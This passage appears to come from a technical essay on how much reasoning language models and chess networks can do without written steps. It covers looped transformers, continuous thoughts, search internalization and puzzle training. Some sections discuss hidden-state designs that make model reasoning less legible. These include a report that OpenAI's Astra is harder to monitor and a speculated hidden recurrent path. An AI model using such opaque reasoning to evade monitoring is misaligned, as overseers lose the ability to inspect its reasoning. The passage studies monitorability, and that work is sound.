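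Other designs pass hidden states back into the model while it writes text. In *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026), the network mixes the top layer's state at one token into the input for the next. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) also passes on results from individual parts of the layers. The text looks normal, but hidden states carry information from token to token for as long as the model keeps writing. Text diffusion models, which revise a whole draft over several rounds, still have only the depth of a single pass if they carry only the readable draft from one round to the next.

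### Memory that persists

A model might also store hidden states and reload them in a later session. If it can read an item, work on it and write the result back, each session can add depth to the results of earlier ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore find no bound in terms of L, T and D. Counting the total number of writes would give a bound, but probably one too high to be useful. Memory in readable text doesn't have this effect, because a person can inspect the reasoning at each note.

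The table compares the designs for a network with 30 layers and 1,000 tokens or thoughts. The last column gives the number of moves along the longest hidden path, leaving out the logarithmic factors.

| Design | Bound on opaque serial depth | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | O(L(log T + log D)) | 30 |
| All layers looped four times | O(4L(log T + log D)) | 120 |
| Recurrent blocks | O((L + T) log D) | 1,030 |
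| Continuous thoughts | O(L × T_cot × (log T + log D)) | 30,000 |
| Persistent hidden memory | None | No fixed limit |

### What loops are worth at equal compute

Two looped models, Huginn and Ouro, have reached about 3 billion weights. Huginn's developers trained it with a random number of loops, from 1 to 64, for each pass. According to The Decoder's *Huginn*, the model beat several open models twice its size on GSM8K and MATH. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced Ouro in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*.

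Comparing looped models with ordinary ones by number of weights makes the looped models look better than they should, because a looped model can have few weights and still use a lot of computation. Running a layer four times takes as much computation as running four different layers. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) compared the models at equal compute. They trained 116 models, each with 20 layers of computation per token. The ordinary version had 20 separate layers. The version with four loops had two layers at the start, four in the middle that ran four times, and two at the end.

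They then estimated how many weights an ordinary model would need to predict text equally well from the same amount of training data:

equivalent weights = weights used once + r^φ × looped weights

Here r is the number of loops. If φ were 1, repeating a layer would be as useful as adding a new one, and if it were 0, repetition would add nothing. The estimate was 0.46, so four loops make the looped weights count about 1.9 times while using four times the computation. A model with 410 million weights and four loops performed like an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as one with a billion. The disadvantage persisted when the researchers trained a pair of models with about 20 times the most computation used in the main experiment.

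In the experiments by Schwethelm and colleagues, looping reduced the number of weights, and therefore memory use, but wasted computation. This is hard to reconcile with a press article by Kahn (2026), *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, which says studies have shown looped transformers matching standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

Predicting ordinary text tests many skills at once, though, and loops help more with mathematics. The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* describes a German experiment on a 12-layer model with about 200 million weights, in which each layer could repeat up to three times. The looped model scored 6.4% higher on mathematics benchmarks than an ordinary 36-layer model that used the same computation. The loops barely helped on questions about social situations and everyday physics. Adding banks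 of extra learned weights raised the everyday-knowledge score by 2%.

This split makes sense because a loop can only rework information already in the weights and the prompt. If a pharmacy changed its hours last week, a model can't learn the new hours by running more loops or generating more continuous thoughts. Persistent memory could retain the new hours, but only if a user had mentioned them before.

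### Difficulties in training

Training a looped model properly means working out how every loop contributed to an error, which takes a lot of compute, so developers often do this for only the last few loops. Schwethelm and colleagues found that this shortcut gave better predictions for the same training compute but reduced φ to 0.38, so each loop became less useful. Widening the connections between loops raised φ to 0.65, which suggests that a φ of 0.46 is specific to their basic design.

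Running more loops at inference doesn't reliably help either. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes looped models as scaling unreliably, Ouro especially clearly. The developers of Nanbeige 4.2, an open model, settled on two passes. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, they found that more passes brought hardly any gain and made training much slower.

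The Chinese company Z.ai avoided some of the extra compute by adding loops after a model's initial training. According to iXBT's *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026), the company found that models trained from scratch with loops did worse than ordinary ones at equal compute. It instead adapted GLM-5, an existing model with 750 billion weights, to run 28 of its layers twice. In the company's controlled comparison on a 30-billion-weight model, this method gave a noticeable improvement with about 10% more training compute.

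Continuous thoughts pose a different problem because the model has no examples to imitate. Written reasoning is plentiful, but *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (2025) points out that no collection of correct hidden thoughts exists. Training has to rely on an indirect measure of a thought's quality, which is whether the text after it is correct.

Coconut deals with this by replacing written steps gradually. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) applies the procedure to GPT-2 (124 million weights) on ProsQA, a set of puzzles that require following links from one entity to another. The model first trains on fully written solutions. Every five passes through the 17,886 training examples, a continuous thought replaces one more written step, until no written steps remain. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds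 that some gradual schedule of this kind is necessary.

CODI, an alternative to Coconut, gives the hidden steps a more direct target. A teacher model writes out its reasoning, and the student learns to match the teacher's answers and its hidden states at certain steps. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tests CODI and Coconut on models of up to 4 billion weights, and *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) applies Coconut to models of 7 to 8 billion.

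The ProsQA experiments are weak evidence for a general method. The validation set has only 300 questions, so an accuracy of around 90% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the results come from a single training run. Good results also wouldn't prove that the continuous thoughts caused them, because Deng and colleagues removed written steps in much the same gradual way without replacing them, and their model still multiplied almost perfectly. A fair test of Coconut needs that procedure as a control. *The Weight of Silence*, which studies chess, argues that the gains come more from the trained weights than from the hidden scratchpad.

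*Full-bandwidth transformer* has an easier training schedule, since most of the training is the same as for an ordinary model, but its experiments stop at models with 1 billion weights. Its design also rules out predicting several tokens at once, a common way to speed up generation, because computing each token requires the previous token's hidden state.

### Whether a hidden loop counts as internalized

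A looped model needs no tool and no written working, so what it can answer immediately counts as internalized at level 1. But it still does the extra computation in its loops, and a model that replaces 50 written steps with 50 loops may save no time. The multiplication model that Deng and colleagues trained, by contrast, became much faster when it stopped writing, because it did all the computation in the passes that produced the answer.

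Continuous thoughts fit the four levels awkwardly. They aren't text, which puts them at level 1, but each takes a full forward pass, as a written token does. It therefore makes sense to report the number of loops or thoughts next to any level 1 score. The internalization ratio also requires this number to stay the same before and after training. Otherwise, a developer who trains a model and doubles its loops will credit the training with gains that came from extra computation.

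The loop count also matters for forecasts because it can change after training. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* notes that a developer can do nearly all the training with few loops and then run the model with many, which isn't possible with an ordinary model of fixed depth. A level 1 failure at two loops therefore doesn't mean the same weights will fail at eight, although Ouro's record is a reason not to count on an improvement.

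### Leading models that use loops

At least two leading models use loops. Z.ai announced GLM-5.4 as a looped transformer in November 2026 and made it available to its coding plan subscribers. The evidence on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is less direct. Kahn writes that after The Information reported in September that Astra used looping, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues replied that the company had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible. Neither model is publicly known to feed back continuous thoughts.

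Pachocki said the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, takes this to mean that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. OpenAI gave Hashim no further detail.

Astra's results without written reasoning have improved by more than a factor of two. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* estimates the length of task, in human working time, that each model can complete with a 50% success rate without written reasoning. Astra's figure is about four times GPT-5.6 Sol's and seven times GPT-4's. Better training could explain this improvement, since GPT-4 may have used little of its depth.

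Another possibility is that the stated depth leaves out a hidden path. To save memory, a looped model might keep only one set of stored results per token, shared across its loops. The first loop on a new token could then use what the last loop computed for the previous token, so the hidden depth would grow with the length of the text. OpenAI has published too little about Astra's design to confirm this or rule it out.

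OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Redwood Research considers greater depth a plausible contributor but says the cause is unclear.

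## Chess and other games: how much lookahead a network absorbs

Chess gives a clearer measurement than language does. Most strong chess programs combine a neural network that judges positions with a search that tries out moves and replies. Developers can switch off the search and see how well the network plays alone. Nearly everything a player needs to know is on the board, so missing facts can't explain the difference in strength with and without search. Elo ratings measure that difference, and a player rated 400 higher than an opponent should score about 91% of the points in their games.

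### How a search trains its own network

Tree search looks at the possible moves in a position, then at the replies to each, then at the replies to those. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, there are about 900 sequences of two moves and 729 million sequences of six. When the program stops going deeper, it evaluates the positions it has reached and works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. Stockfish, currently the strongest engine, saves time by skipping branches that can't affect the choice.

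DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) examined far fewer positions because a network told it where to look. The network has two outputs: a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value, which predicts the result of the game. The search consists of many simulations. Each one starts from the current position and goes down the tree, at every step taking the move with the highest total of

average value so far + c × policy probability × √(visits to the position) ÷ (1 + visits to the move)

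The constant c sets how much the program explores. The second term is large for moves with a high policy probability and shrinks as visits accumulate, so the program soon stops favoring a promising move if its results are bad. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path. After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits.

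The visits then become training data. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe the procedure for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. The engine plays against itself, searching before every move. Training then adjusts the policy to match each move's share of the visits and the value to match the game's final result. Suppose the policy gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the search finds that it wins and visits it in 340 of 400 simulations. The training target for the sacrifice is 85%, so in similar positions a single forward pass will later suggest it without search.

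This loop internalizes search, but it also renews the gap between the network alone and the network with search. Once the network has caught up with its old search, the next search starts from better guesses and gets more out of the same 400 simulations. The gap closes permanently only when search no longer changes the chosen move. A network could reach that point in tic-tac-toe, but chess engines still gain a great deal from search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both of which search. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) gave Leela a better network, and the full engine gained more than 100 points, which also raised the level that a network without search would have to match.

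### A student of Stockfish

How much a network can absorb is easier to see when the search it copies stays the same. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and ran Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. Their dataset, ChessBench, has 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which took about 8,864 days of computing to produce. They trained transformers to predict these estimates, the largest of which has 270 million weights and 16 layers.

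The table compares this student with its teacher, and compares two other engines with and without their search. The ratings come from one tournament. A puzzle counts as solved only if the player plays the whole line correctly.

| | Elo without search | Elo with search | Gap | Puzzles without search | Puzzles with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (400 simulations) | 1777 | 2470 | 693 | 56.1% | 95.6% |
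| Leela (400 simulations) | 2292 | 2858 | 566 | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| ChessBench student and Stockfish teacher | 2299 | 2711 | 412 | 95.4% | 99.8% |

Memorization can't explain the student's results, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data. But how much of the teacher it absorbed depends on the measure. An untrained network would solve almost no puzzles, so the internalization ratio for puzzles is about 0.96. Yet the student fails 4.6% of puzzles, 23 times the teacher's 0.2%. One bad move can lose a game, and a rating gap of 412 points means the student should score only about one point in twelve against its teacher. Stockfish also plays better when it can divide its time freely. With 1.5 seconds for the whole position, about as long as the labelling took, it rates 2935 and the gap grows to 636 points.

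The student's grandmaster-level rating of 2895 comes from fast games against people on Lichess. Against other programs there, its rating was 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because people resign lost positions that the student might have failed to win, and because programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

The "searchless" student also relies on a small amount of search. It takes a position and one candidate move as input, so a program has to run it once for every legal move, about 30 times per decision, and pick the highest score, which amounts to a search one move deep. Results from AlphaZero and Leela suggest how much such a search helps. When their value networks score every position one move ahead, they rate 1992 and 2418, compared with 1777 and 2292 for a single pass of the policy. Looking one move ahead therefore provides roughly 31% of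 AlphaZero's gain from search and 22% of Leela's.

A network can do without those extra passes if its design suits the game. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a 15-layer network that represents each square as a token and learns how squares relate on a chessboard, where a bishop in one corner can attack the opposite corner. With one pass per decision, it was rated 2347, compared with 2299 for the ChessBench student on the same scale, and it used about a thirtieth of the computation. It was still rated 123 points below AlphaZero with 400 simulations.

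Ruoss and colleagues also tested whether more layers help. In small models, puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with eight layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. All the models had the same number of weights, so the deeper ones had narrower layers. The apparent plateau near 16 layers therefore doesn't show that a large network would stop improving if its developers added layers and kept the width the same. The test also used only 1,000 puzzles, which makes differences of two points hard to distinguish from chance, and a four-layer model did much worse than a two-layer one, which suggests that training was uneven.

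### Longer checkmates

A network that can look only a limited distance ahead should do worse on puzzles with longer solutions. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested BT4, a 15-layer Leela network, on checkmate puzzles. BT4 used one forward pass per move and no search. A mate in five takes five moves by the winning side and four replies.

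Lin and colleagues don't specify whether a correct first move was enough or BT4 had to play the whole line. If only the first move counted, the figures measure the effect of distance directly. If the whole line counted, some of the decline comes from longer lines offering more chances to go wrong. The second and third rows below show what the scores would mean in that case.

| | Mate in 1 | Mate in 2 | Mate in 3 | Mate in 4 | Mate in 5 |
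|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported accuracy | 0.996 | 0.970 | 0.890 | 0.776 | 0.707 |
| Average accuracy per move | 0.996 | 0.985 | 0.962 | 0.939 | 0.933 |
| Estimated accuracy on the first move | 0.996 | 0.974 | 0.918 | 0.872 | 0.911 |

The second row takes a root of each score to match the number of moves, such as the fifth root of 0.707 for mates in five. If BT4 found the right move 99.6% of the time at every distance from mate, it would solve 98% of the mates in five. It solves 71%, so most of the decline remains after the correction.

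Accuracy on whole puzzles doesn't isolate the difficulty of the first move, because a mate in five becomes a mate in four after one correct move. If the rest of the puzzle is about as hard as a mate-in-four puzzle, first-move accuracy at mate in five is the mate-in-five accuracy divided by the mate-in-four accuracy, 0.707 ÷ 0.776, or 0.911. On this estimate, first-move errors rise from 0.4% at mate in one to about 13% at mate in four, then fall to 9% at mate in five. Distance to mate matters a lot over the first few moves, but there is no sign of a cutoff in BT4's lookahead.

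Long mates may also be hard because they are rarer, so a network has probably had less practice with them. Lin and colleagues found only 5,000 mate-in-five puzzles to test, compared with 20,000 for each shorter length. A fair test of the effect of distance would compare short and long puzzles that are equally common in training.

### Lookahead inside the network

Researchers have also looked for future moves in the network's internal numbers. One method is to run the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version with a different best move, then copy the numbers for a single square from the altered run into the original one. If the network becomes much less likely to choose the right move, it was using information held at that square. Jenner and colleagues (2024) used this method on a Leela network and found large effects at the square where the player's second move would land, after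 the opponent's reply.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the test to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, counting both players' moves, so the seventh is the player's own fourth. One attention head seems to carry information from the squares of later moves back to the square of the first, and the signal is weaker for moves further ahead. A simple classifier given the network's activations predicted the seventh move's square with low accuracy, though better than one given activations from a network with random weights. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of this network's lookahead, and acknowledges that sophisticated pattern matching could produce the same results.

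A network can also find a good move in an earlier layer and still not play it. Sandmann and colleagues fed the activations after each layer of a 15-layer Leela network into its output stage to see which move it would have played at that point. In many puzzles that the full network got wrong, an earlier layer had the right answer. They call these forgotten puzzles, and 57% of those in their general test set involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the puzzles the network solved. The signs of lookahead were still present, but the last layers shifted the choice towards safer play.

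Adjusting values in the network's late layers to give less weight to the opponent's threats raised its accuracy on a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%. The same adjustment recovered 71.7% of a separate set of forgotten puzzles. It also made the network fail 129 puzzles in the general set that it had previously solved, so the original weight on threats sometimes helps.

The published figures imply that about two in five of the network's failures were forgotten puzzles. The network failed about 1,140 of the 10,000 puzzles. The adjustment fixed 519 of these, made up of 62.4% of the forgotten ones and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Those percentages add up to 519 only if about 450 of the failures were forgotten puzzles. Some of these will have been solved by luck, since each of the 15 layers is another chance to hit the right answer, but the adjustment's success suggests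 that many were not. For those puzzles, the network had enough layers to find the answer.

When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on forgotten puzzles, it gave the right move 93.1% of the visits on average, so the training target wasn't the cause either. More likely, such positions hardly ever came up in training, and the network's general preference for safety carried over to cases where the safe move was wrong.

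The network's rating was 1082 after 11 layers, 1670 after 14 and 2268 after all 15. The last layers of any network turn its internal numbers into a choice of move, so cutting them off will always make it look much weaker. We therefore can't conclude from these ratings that a sixteenth layer would add hundreds of points.

### Unfamiliar positions

Search works from the rules, so it should handle strange positions better than a network that has learned from ordinary games. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of 270 million weights to copy Stockfish's moves, using data that excluded every position with, for example, three white queens. On puzzles with such positions, it solved 54.7% of the lines, not much below its 58.8% on ordinary puzzles. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2%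 of its moves were legal, but only 2.0% matched Stockfish's first choice.

The network also played Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start. It rated 115 points above Stockfish set to level 2 of 20 in standard chess, but 124 points below the same version in Chess960. On Lichess, where it played mostly outside such engine tournaments, its ratings for the two games were nearly the same (1550 and 1571), perhaps because people also depend on openings they have memorized.

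Training on Chess960 seems to remove the problem. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-weight transformer on several games, including Chess960, and compared it with the ChessBench student, which had seen only standard chess. Both were about 145 points ahead of Stockfish's level 10 in standard chess. In Chess960 the new model kept a lead of 137 points, while the student's fell to 67. The student's loss is real, but much smaller than the drop towards amateur level that *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) attributes to it.

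### Search outside the model and search in its text

The model built by Schultz and colleagues has the architecture of a language model but was trained only on games. Given a position, it can list the legal moves with their estimated chances of winning, and then the best move. It can also compute the position after a move, so a search program can use it without a separate chess engine to supply the rules.

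In what the researchers call external search, a program runs an AlphaZero-style search and calls the model at each step. This is level 4 in the terms used here. The estimated ratings rise steadily with the number of simulations:

| Simulations | None | 100 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 2923 | 2988 | 3088 | 3131 | 3157 | 3209 |

In internal search, the model writes out a search tree before choosing a move, having been trained on search trees converted into text. The prompt sets how many moves to consider at each turn and how far ahead to look. The model then lists the moves, follows the best few, evaluates the resulting positions and carries the values back to the first move. In one example, it initially favoured a losing move, then found the only winning one by following three lines one step further. It produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6%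 of 5,980 positions.

Internal search moves the search from level 4 to level 2. The model has internalized the method of searching, so it no longer needs a program to direct it. It still has to generate tokens for every position it examines, and its rating rises with the number of tokens. A model that writes a small tree will still miss what a larger tree would have found.

Search also helps in simpler games. In Connect Four, 100 simulations raised the model's rating by 244 points, and 1,000 raised it by 401. In Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board, 500 simulations added 335 points. A small part of these gains may come from a better way of scoring moves, which was worth about 50 points in chess. The first 100 simulations added more in Connect Four than in chess, though Connect Four is far less complex, so the gain from search is not a reliable measure of a game's complexity.

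### Trading training for search

A developer can make a game-playing program stronger by training it more beforehand or by having it search more at every move. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, found that Hex programs could reach the same strength with more training and less search, or the other way round.

The chess results allow a rough comparison between more search and a larger network. In the experiment by Schultz and colleagues, going from 100 to 2,000 simulations added 221 points, about 51 per doubling. In ChessBench, going from 9 million to 136 million weights added 234 points, about 60 per doubling, and the next doubling, to 270 million, added 40. Points on the two scales aren't strictly comparable, but doubling either simulations or weights roughly doubles the computation per move, so neither was clearly more efficient. The larger network also takes more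 computation to train.

Size may already have stopped helping at the top of that range. *CHSM8* (October 2026), a study of a chess model that follows instructions about style, rated the ChessBench models at 2403, 2584 and 2505 against Stockfish, from smallest to largest. Better training or design can help more than size or search. The same study tested ChessLFM, a network of 231 million weights that gained about 310 points from its own search but took 30 times as long per move. Two of the study's own models, using one pass per move, still beat it by the equivalent of 50 to 70 points. But they rated lower than ChessLFM against Stockfish, so their advantage depends on the opponent.

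### A limit of depth, or of scale and training

Some of the evidence is consistent with a limit on how far ahead a network can look. BT4's accuracy falls as mates get longer, the internal signs of lookahead fade by the seventh move, and search still raises the rating of every network tested. The theorem that confines fixed-depth transformers to TC0 can't settle the question, because it concerns inputs of growing size and a chessboard always has 64 squares.

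Looking many moves ahead also needs less serial depth than it seems to. If each position has 30 legal moves, picking the best one takes five rounds of pairwise comparison, so working back through a tree six moves deep takes about 30 rounds. In principle, a network could evaluate all 729 million final positions at once, but no real network is nearly wide enough. Search programs examine far fewer positions because they work in sequence, using what they find in one branch to decide where to look next. A network of ordinary width would need many more layers to do the same.

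A single pass therefore does less computation overall than a search, and depth is only part of the difference. A search with 400 simulations runs the network about 400 times. Lin and colleagues also found that BT4 works on different moves largely in parallel. The internal features that mattered most for its top two choices overlapped by only 7% on average. This suits a wide, shallow network but leaves little capacity for following one line many moves ahead.

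Other failures clearly come from training, including the forgotten puzzles and the student's poorer play in Chess960. Another comes from the ChessBench labels, which gave every forced mate a winning chance of 100%. The student therefore couldn't tell a mate in three from a mate in five, and sometimes made aimless moves in a won position without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this on Lichess by letting Stockfish choose among the winning moves. Schultz and colleagues trained their model to output the engine's preferred move, and it could then finish games without help.

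If training were the whole explanation, a network trained specifically to play without search should catch up quickly. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) tried this in August with the same BT4 network, in *Beyond Search-Imitation*. They point out that copying a search is poor preparation for playing without one, because the visit counts are only an approximate guide to the best move and the training games contain positions reached by a stronger player that searches. So they had BT4 play against itself with one pass per move, rewarded it for winning, and penalized it for dropping moves that the original network rated as promising.

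After about 2,000 training steps, accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and accuracy on mates in four rose from 77% to 81%. Playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. The gains came almost entirely from near misses. In 71% of the original network's failures, the right move was its second choice, and training fixed no failure where the original network had given the solution a probability below about 5%.

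A second version, trained only on puzzles, improved most at puzzles but lost about 260 Elo points. Puzzle scores can therefore be a misleading measure of internalized search. A player solving a puzzle knows that a winning move exists, but most positions in a real game have no such move, and a network that always looks for a sacrifice will lose.

The run was short and BT4 was already very good, so longer training might achieve more. But the small gain suggests that the remaining failures are of two kinds. In some, the network already gives the right move some probability, and better training can raise it. In others, the right move gets almost no probability, so more training of this kind has nothing to reinforce. A larger or deeper network might solve those. Nobody has yet tried to separate the two explanations by comparing large networks with the same width, data and training but different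 numbers of layers.

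## Puzzles that can only be solved by trial and error

A chess network that plays without search has to choose a move within its layers. A language model with a chain of thought can write down a guess, follow it until something goes wrong, and go back to try another. Training on written examples of such a search teaches a model to search in writing, at level 2, for some puzzles, but for others the model learns to write text that only looks like a search and gets almost every answer wrong.

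The best-documented failure comes from a 2026 contest, the NVIDIA Nemotron Model Reasoning Challenge. According to NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard*, some 4,000 teams started from the same open model, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B. They could submit only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights trained while the model's own weights stay fixed. The model had no tools during the test, and its reasoning and answer had to fit into 7,680 tokens. One entrant tried to turn exact programs into chains of thought and recorded where this failed in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (Patel, 2026).

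### Nine tasks with known solvers

Each of the contest's nine tasks comes from a program that generates puzzles by a fixed procedure, and the same programs produced the hidden test and the 9,500 public examples. Patel worked out the procedures and wrote a solver for each task. The solvers output their steps in words for newly generated puzzles, and the model trained on that text. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

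| Task | Untrained model | Solver | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman numerals | 95.9 | 100 | about 100 |
| Unit conversion | 74.5 | 100 | about 100 |
| Distance fallen under gravity | 58.5 | 100 | about 100 |
| Letter-substitution cipher | 30.6 | 100 | about 99 |
| Bit puzzles | 8.0 | 98.9 | 67.8 |
| Equations, operator seen in the examples | 28.7 | 95.1 | 83 |
| Equations, new operator | 3.7 | 20.6 | 18 |
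| Cryptarithms, operator seen in the examples | 0.3 | 71 | 1–7 |
| Cryptarithms, new operator | 0.0 | 59 | 2 |

On the first four tasks, the model internalized nearly all of the solver, but on cryptarithms with a familiar operator, its internalization ratio was below 0.1. Patel tried eleven ways of writing out the cryptarithm search, then reinforcement learning and training on the model's own correct answers, and never got above 7%.

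### A small cryptarithm

In a cryptarithm, each symbol stands for a different digit. For example, in AB + CC = CDD, AB is a two-digit number with the digits A and B. Two two-digit numbers add up to less than 200, so C must be 1. Then AB + 11 must be at least 100 and end in two equal digits, which leaves only 89 + 11 = 100. This is a forward derivation, a solution written from left to right without guessing or backtracking.

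The contest's cryptarithms lack most of these footholds. They hide the operation, which may be any of more than 20, and some puzzles write all their numbers backwards. Suppose the example reads AB ? CC = CDD. If the operation is addition and the numbers are backwards, it means BA + CC = DDC, which has eight solutions, including 20 + 99 = 119 and 40 + 77 = 117. A second equation, BD ? DB = EE, rules out the ordinary reading, because 90 + 09 = 99 would make B and E the same digit. It also rules out two of the eight backwards solutions. That leaves six, and the solver still has to test subtraction, multiplication and the other operations. A solver has to pick a possibility, follow it through the other equations, and back up when one of them fails.

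The letter-substitution cipher also has a hidden code, but the model learned to solve it almost perfectly. Its solver fills in a word only when exactly one entry in a 77-word list fits, so it never has to undo a step. Each new word reveals letters that help with the next. When Patel restricted the cryptarithm solver to steps that never need undoing, it completed 1 of 659 puzzles. Even with guessing, it solves about 71%, since about a quarter of the puzzles have more than one answer that fits the examples.

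### Correct sums and wrong conclusions

Patel checked 100 of the trained model's cryptarithm solutions line by line, 7,566 lines in all. On lines that eliminate a possibility, the arithmetic was right 97% to 100% of the time, but the conclusion drawn from it was right only 16% to 57% of the time, depending on the type of line.

In one solution, the model was looking for a product ending in 4. It correctly wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, but then wrote on the same line that nothing matched, and discarded the correct operation. Patel attributes this to the model having learned "none matches, drop" as a stock phrase. During training, the phrase always followed numbers that justified it, so the model could predict it well without comparing the numbers. When the model wrote its own solutions, it produced the phrase whether or not it was true. The training error did not reveal the problem, because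 it fell almost to zero in repeated runs while accuracy stayed near 5%.

This mistake looks like a fault in what the training text taught, not evidence that the network can't solve cryptarithms, because comparing two digits on the same line takes no search and hardly any serial depth. But when Patel tried a version in which every verdict repeated the evidence for it, accuracy didn't improve. In versions that wrote out the backtracking in full, the model kept no usable record of what it had tried, repeatedly returned to the same attempt, and ran out of tokens on 64% to 72% of puzzles.

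### Revealing the key

To test whether the search was the cause, Patel trained the model on cryptarithms with varying amounts of the key, which lists the digit each symbol stands for. Accuracy was 3% with no key, 4.8% with half of it and 57.1% with all of it.

With ten symbols, half the key reduces the possible assignments of digits from 3,628,800 to 120, yet the model still solved only 2 of 42 puzzles. With the full key it solved 24, a difference far too large to be chance. This suggests that the size of the search matters less than whether the model has to search at all, though with so few puzzles, the true accuracy with half the key could be as high as 16%. The full key also supplied information that some of the original puzzles lack, but that ambiguity can't explain much of the gain, because a solver without any key reaches 71%.

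Even with the full key, the model has to try operations one by one to find the hidden one. The ordinary equations in the contest require the same search, and the model solved 83% of those when it had seen the operator. So it could learn to search a short list of independent options. It had trouble when one guess determined which later guesses were possible and a contradiction several steps later meant undoing some of those guesses.

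The record of a search, including its dead ends, is also text written from left to right, so a model could imitate it as an honest chain of thought. Patel therefore goes too far in concluding that puzzles of this kind have none. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer can carry out any polynomial-time computation if it writes enough steps, so there are weights that would let a model search in writing. It is still unknown whether training finds those weights and whether the search fits in the space allowed.

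### Searches that models did learn

An older result showed that a model can learn to do some searches itself. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024) used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. One model trained on the best solutions to 500,000 problems, and another trained on records of search programs, including their mistakes and dead ends. The second model solved more problems. It did only slightly worse than the average of the programs it imitated, although it had to do the arithmetic and keep track of the position itself. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) reports that training on shortened Countdown records caused no loss of performance, so a model can apparently learn to do part of a search without writing it out.

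Patel also had some success with search on the bit puzzles. Each puzzle gives seven to ten examples of one eight-bit string turning into another, such as 10100011 into 11011001. The hidden rule combines up to three shifted or rotated copies of the input. Patel's hand-written solutions tended to give the rule without showing how to find it, and models trained on them solved only about 5% of the puzzles.

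The alternative was to let a partly trained model attempt the puzzles, keep the solutions that reached the right answer, and train on those. Two rounds of this raised accuracy from 52.6% to 65.6% and then 67.8%. The share of solutions that ran out of tokens fell from 18.6% to 0.2%; the solutions kept for training had all finished within the token limit. But the method needs a model that already succeeds fairly often. The untrained model solved 8% of the puzzles, so most of the improvement came before self-training began.

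Progress then stopped. The model was right only half the time on rules that combine three copies of the input, and Patel took this to be the limit of what the base model could search.

It wasn't the limit. Another team in the same contest, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs String Matching, Backtracking, and Error Recovery*, trained an adapter that solved 96.1% of 1,602 bit puzzles, including 93.8% of those with three inputs. Their method starts by listing, for every output bit, the 22 values that it might depend on, one for each possible shift or rotation and one for the unshifted input. Then it works as follows:

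1. Find two output bits that differ although their 22 values are nearly the same. If only one value differs, the rule must depend on it. If several differ, the rule must depend on at least one of them.
2. Choose a small set of values that accounts for all such differences, trying the most frequent ones first.
3. Write a table showing the output for each combination of the chosen values. If the same combination gives 0 in one place and 1 in another, the set is wrong, so go back and try a different one.

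The model trained on written examples of this procedure, including backtracking. It succeeds mostly because it needs little trial and error. It attempted 1,295 puzzles without backtracking, because step 1 extracts good clues before any guessing starts. It backtracked on 279 puzzles, and more than five times on 83 of them. Since it failed only 62 puzzles altogether, it must have solved at least 217 of those 279. About half of its failures were solutions that ran past the token limit.

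The model may not have done all of the checking itself. In the training examples, a separate program supplied the result of each check in step 3, and the model was not trained to predict that text. Agnihotri and colleagues describe the trained model as searching autonomously, but they don't say clearly whether the program also supplied results during the 96.1% test. If it did, part of the score is due to an outside verifier. The contest allowed no such help, and the team's full entry finished seventh.

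### Memorizing the hard part

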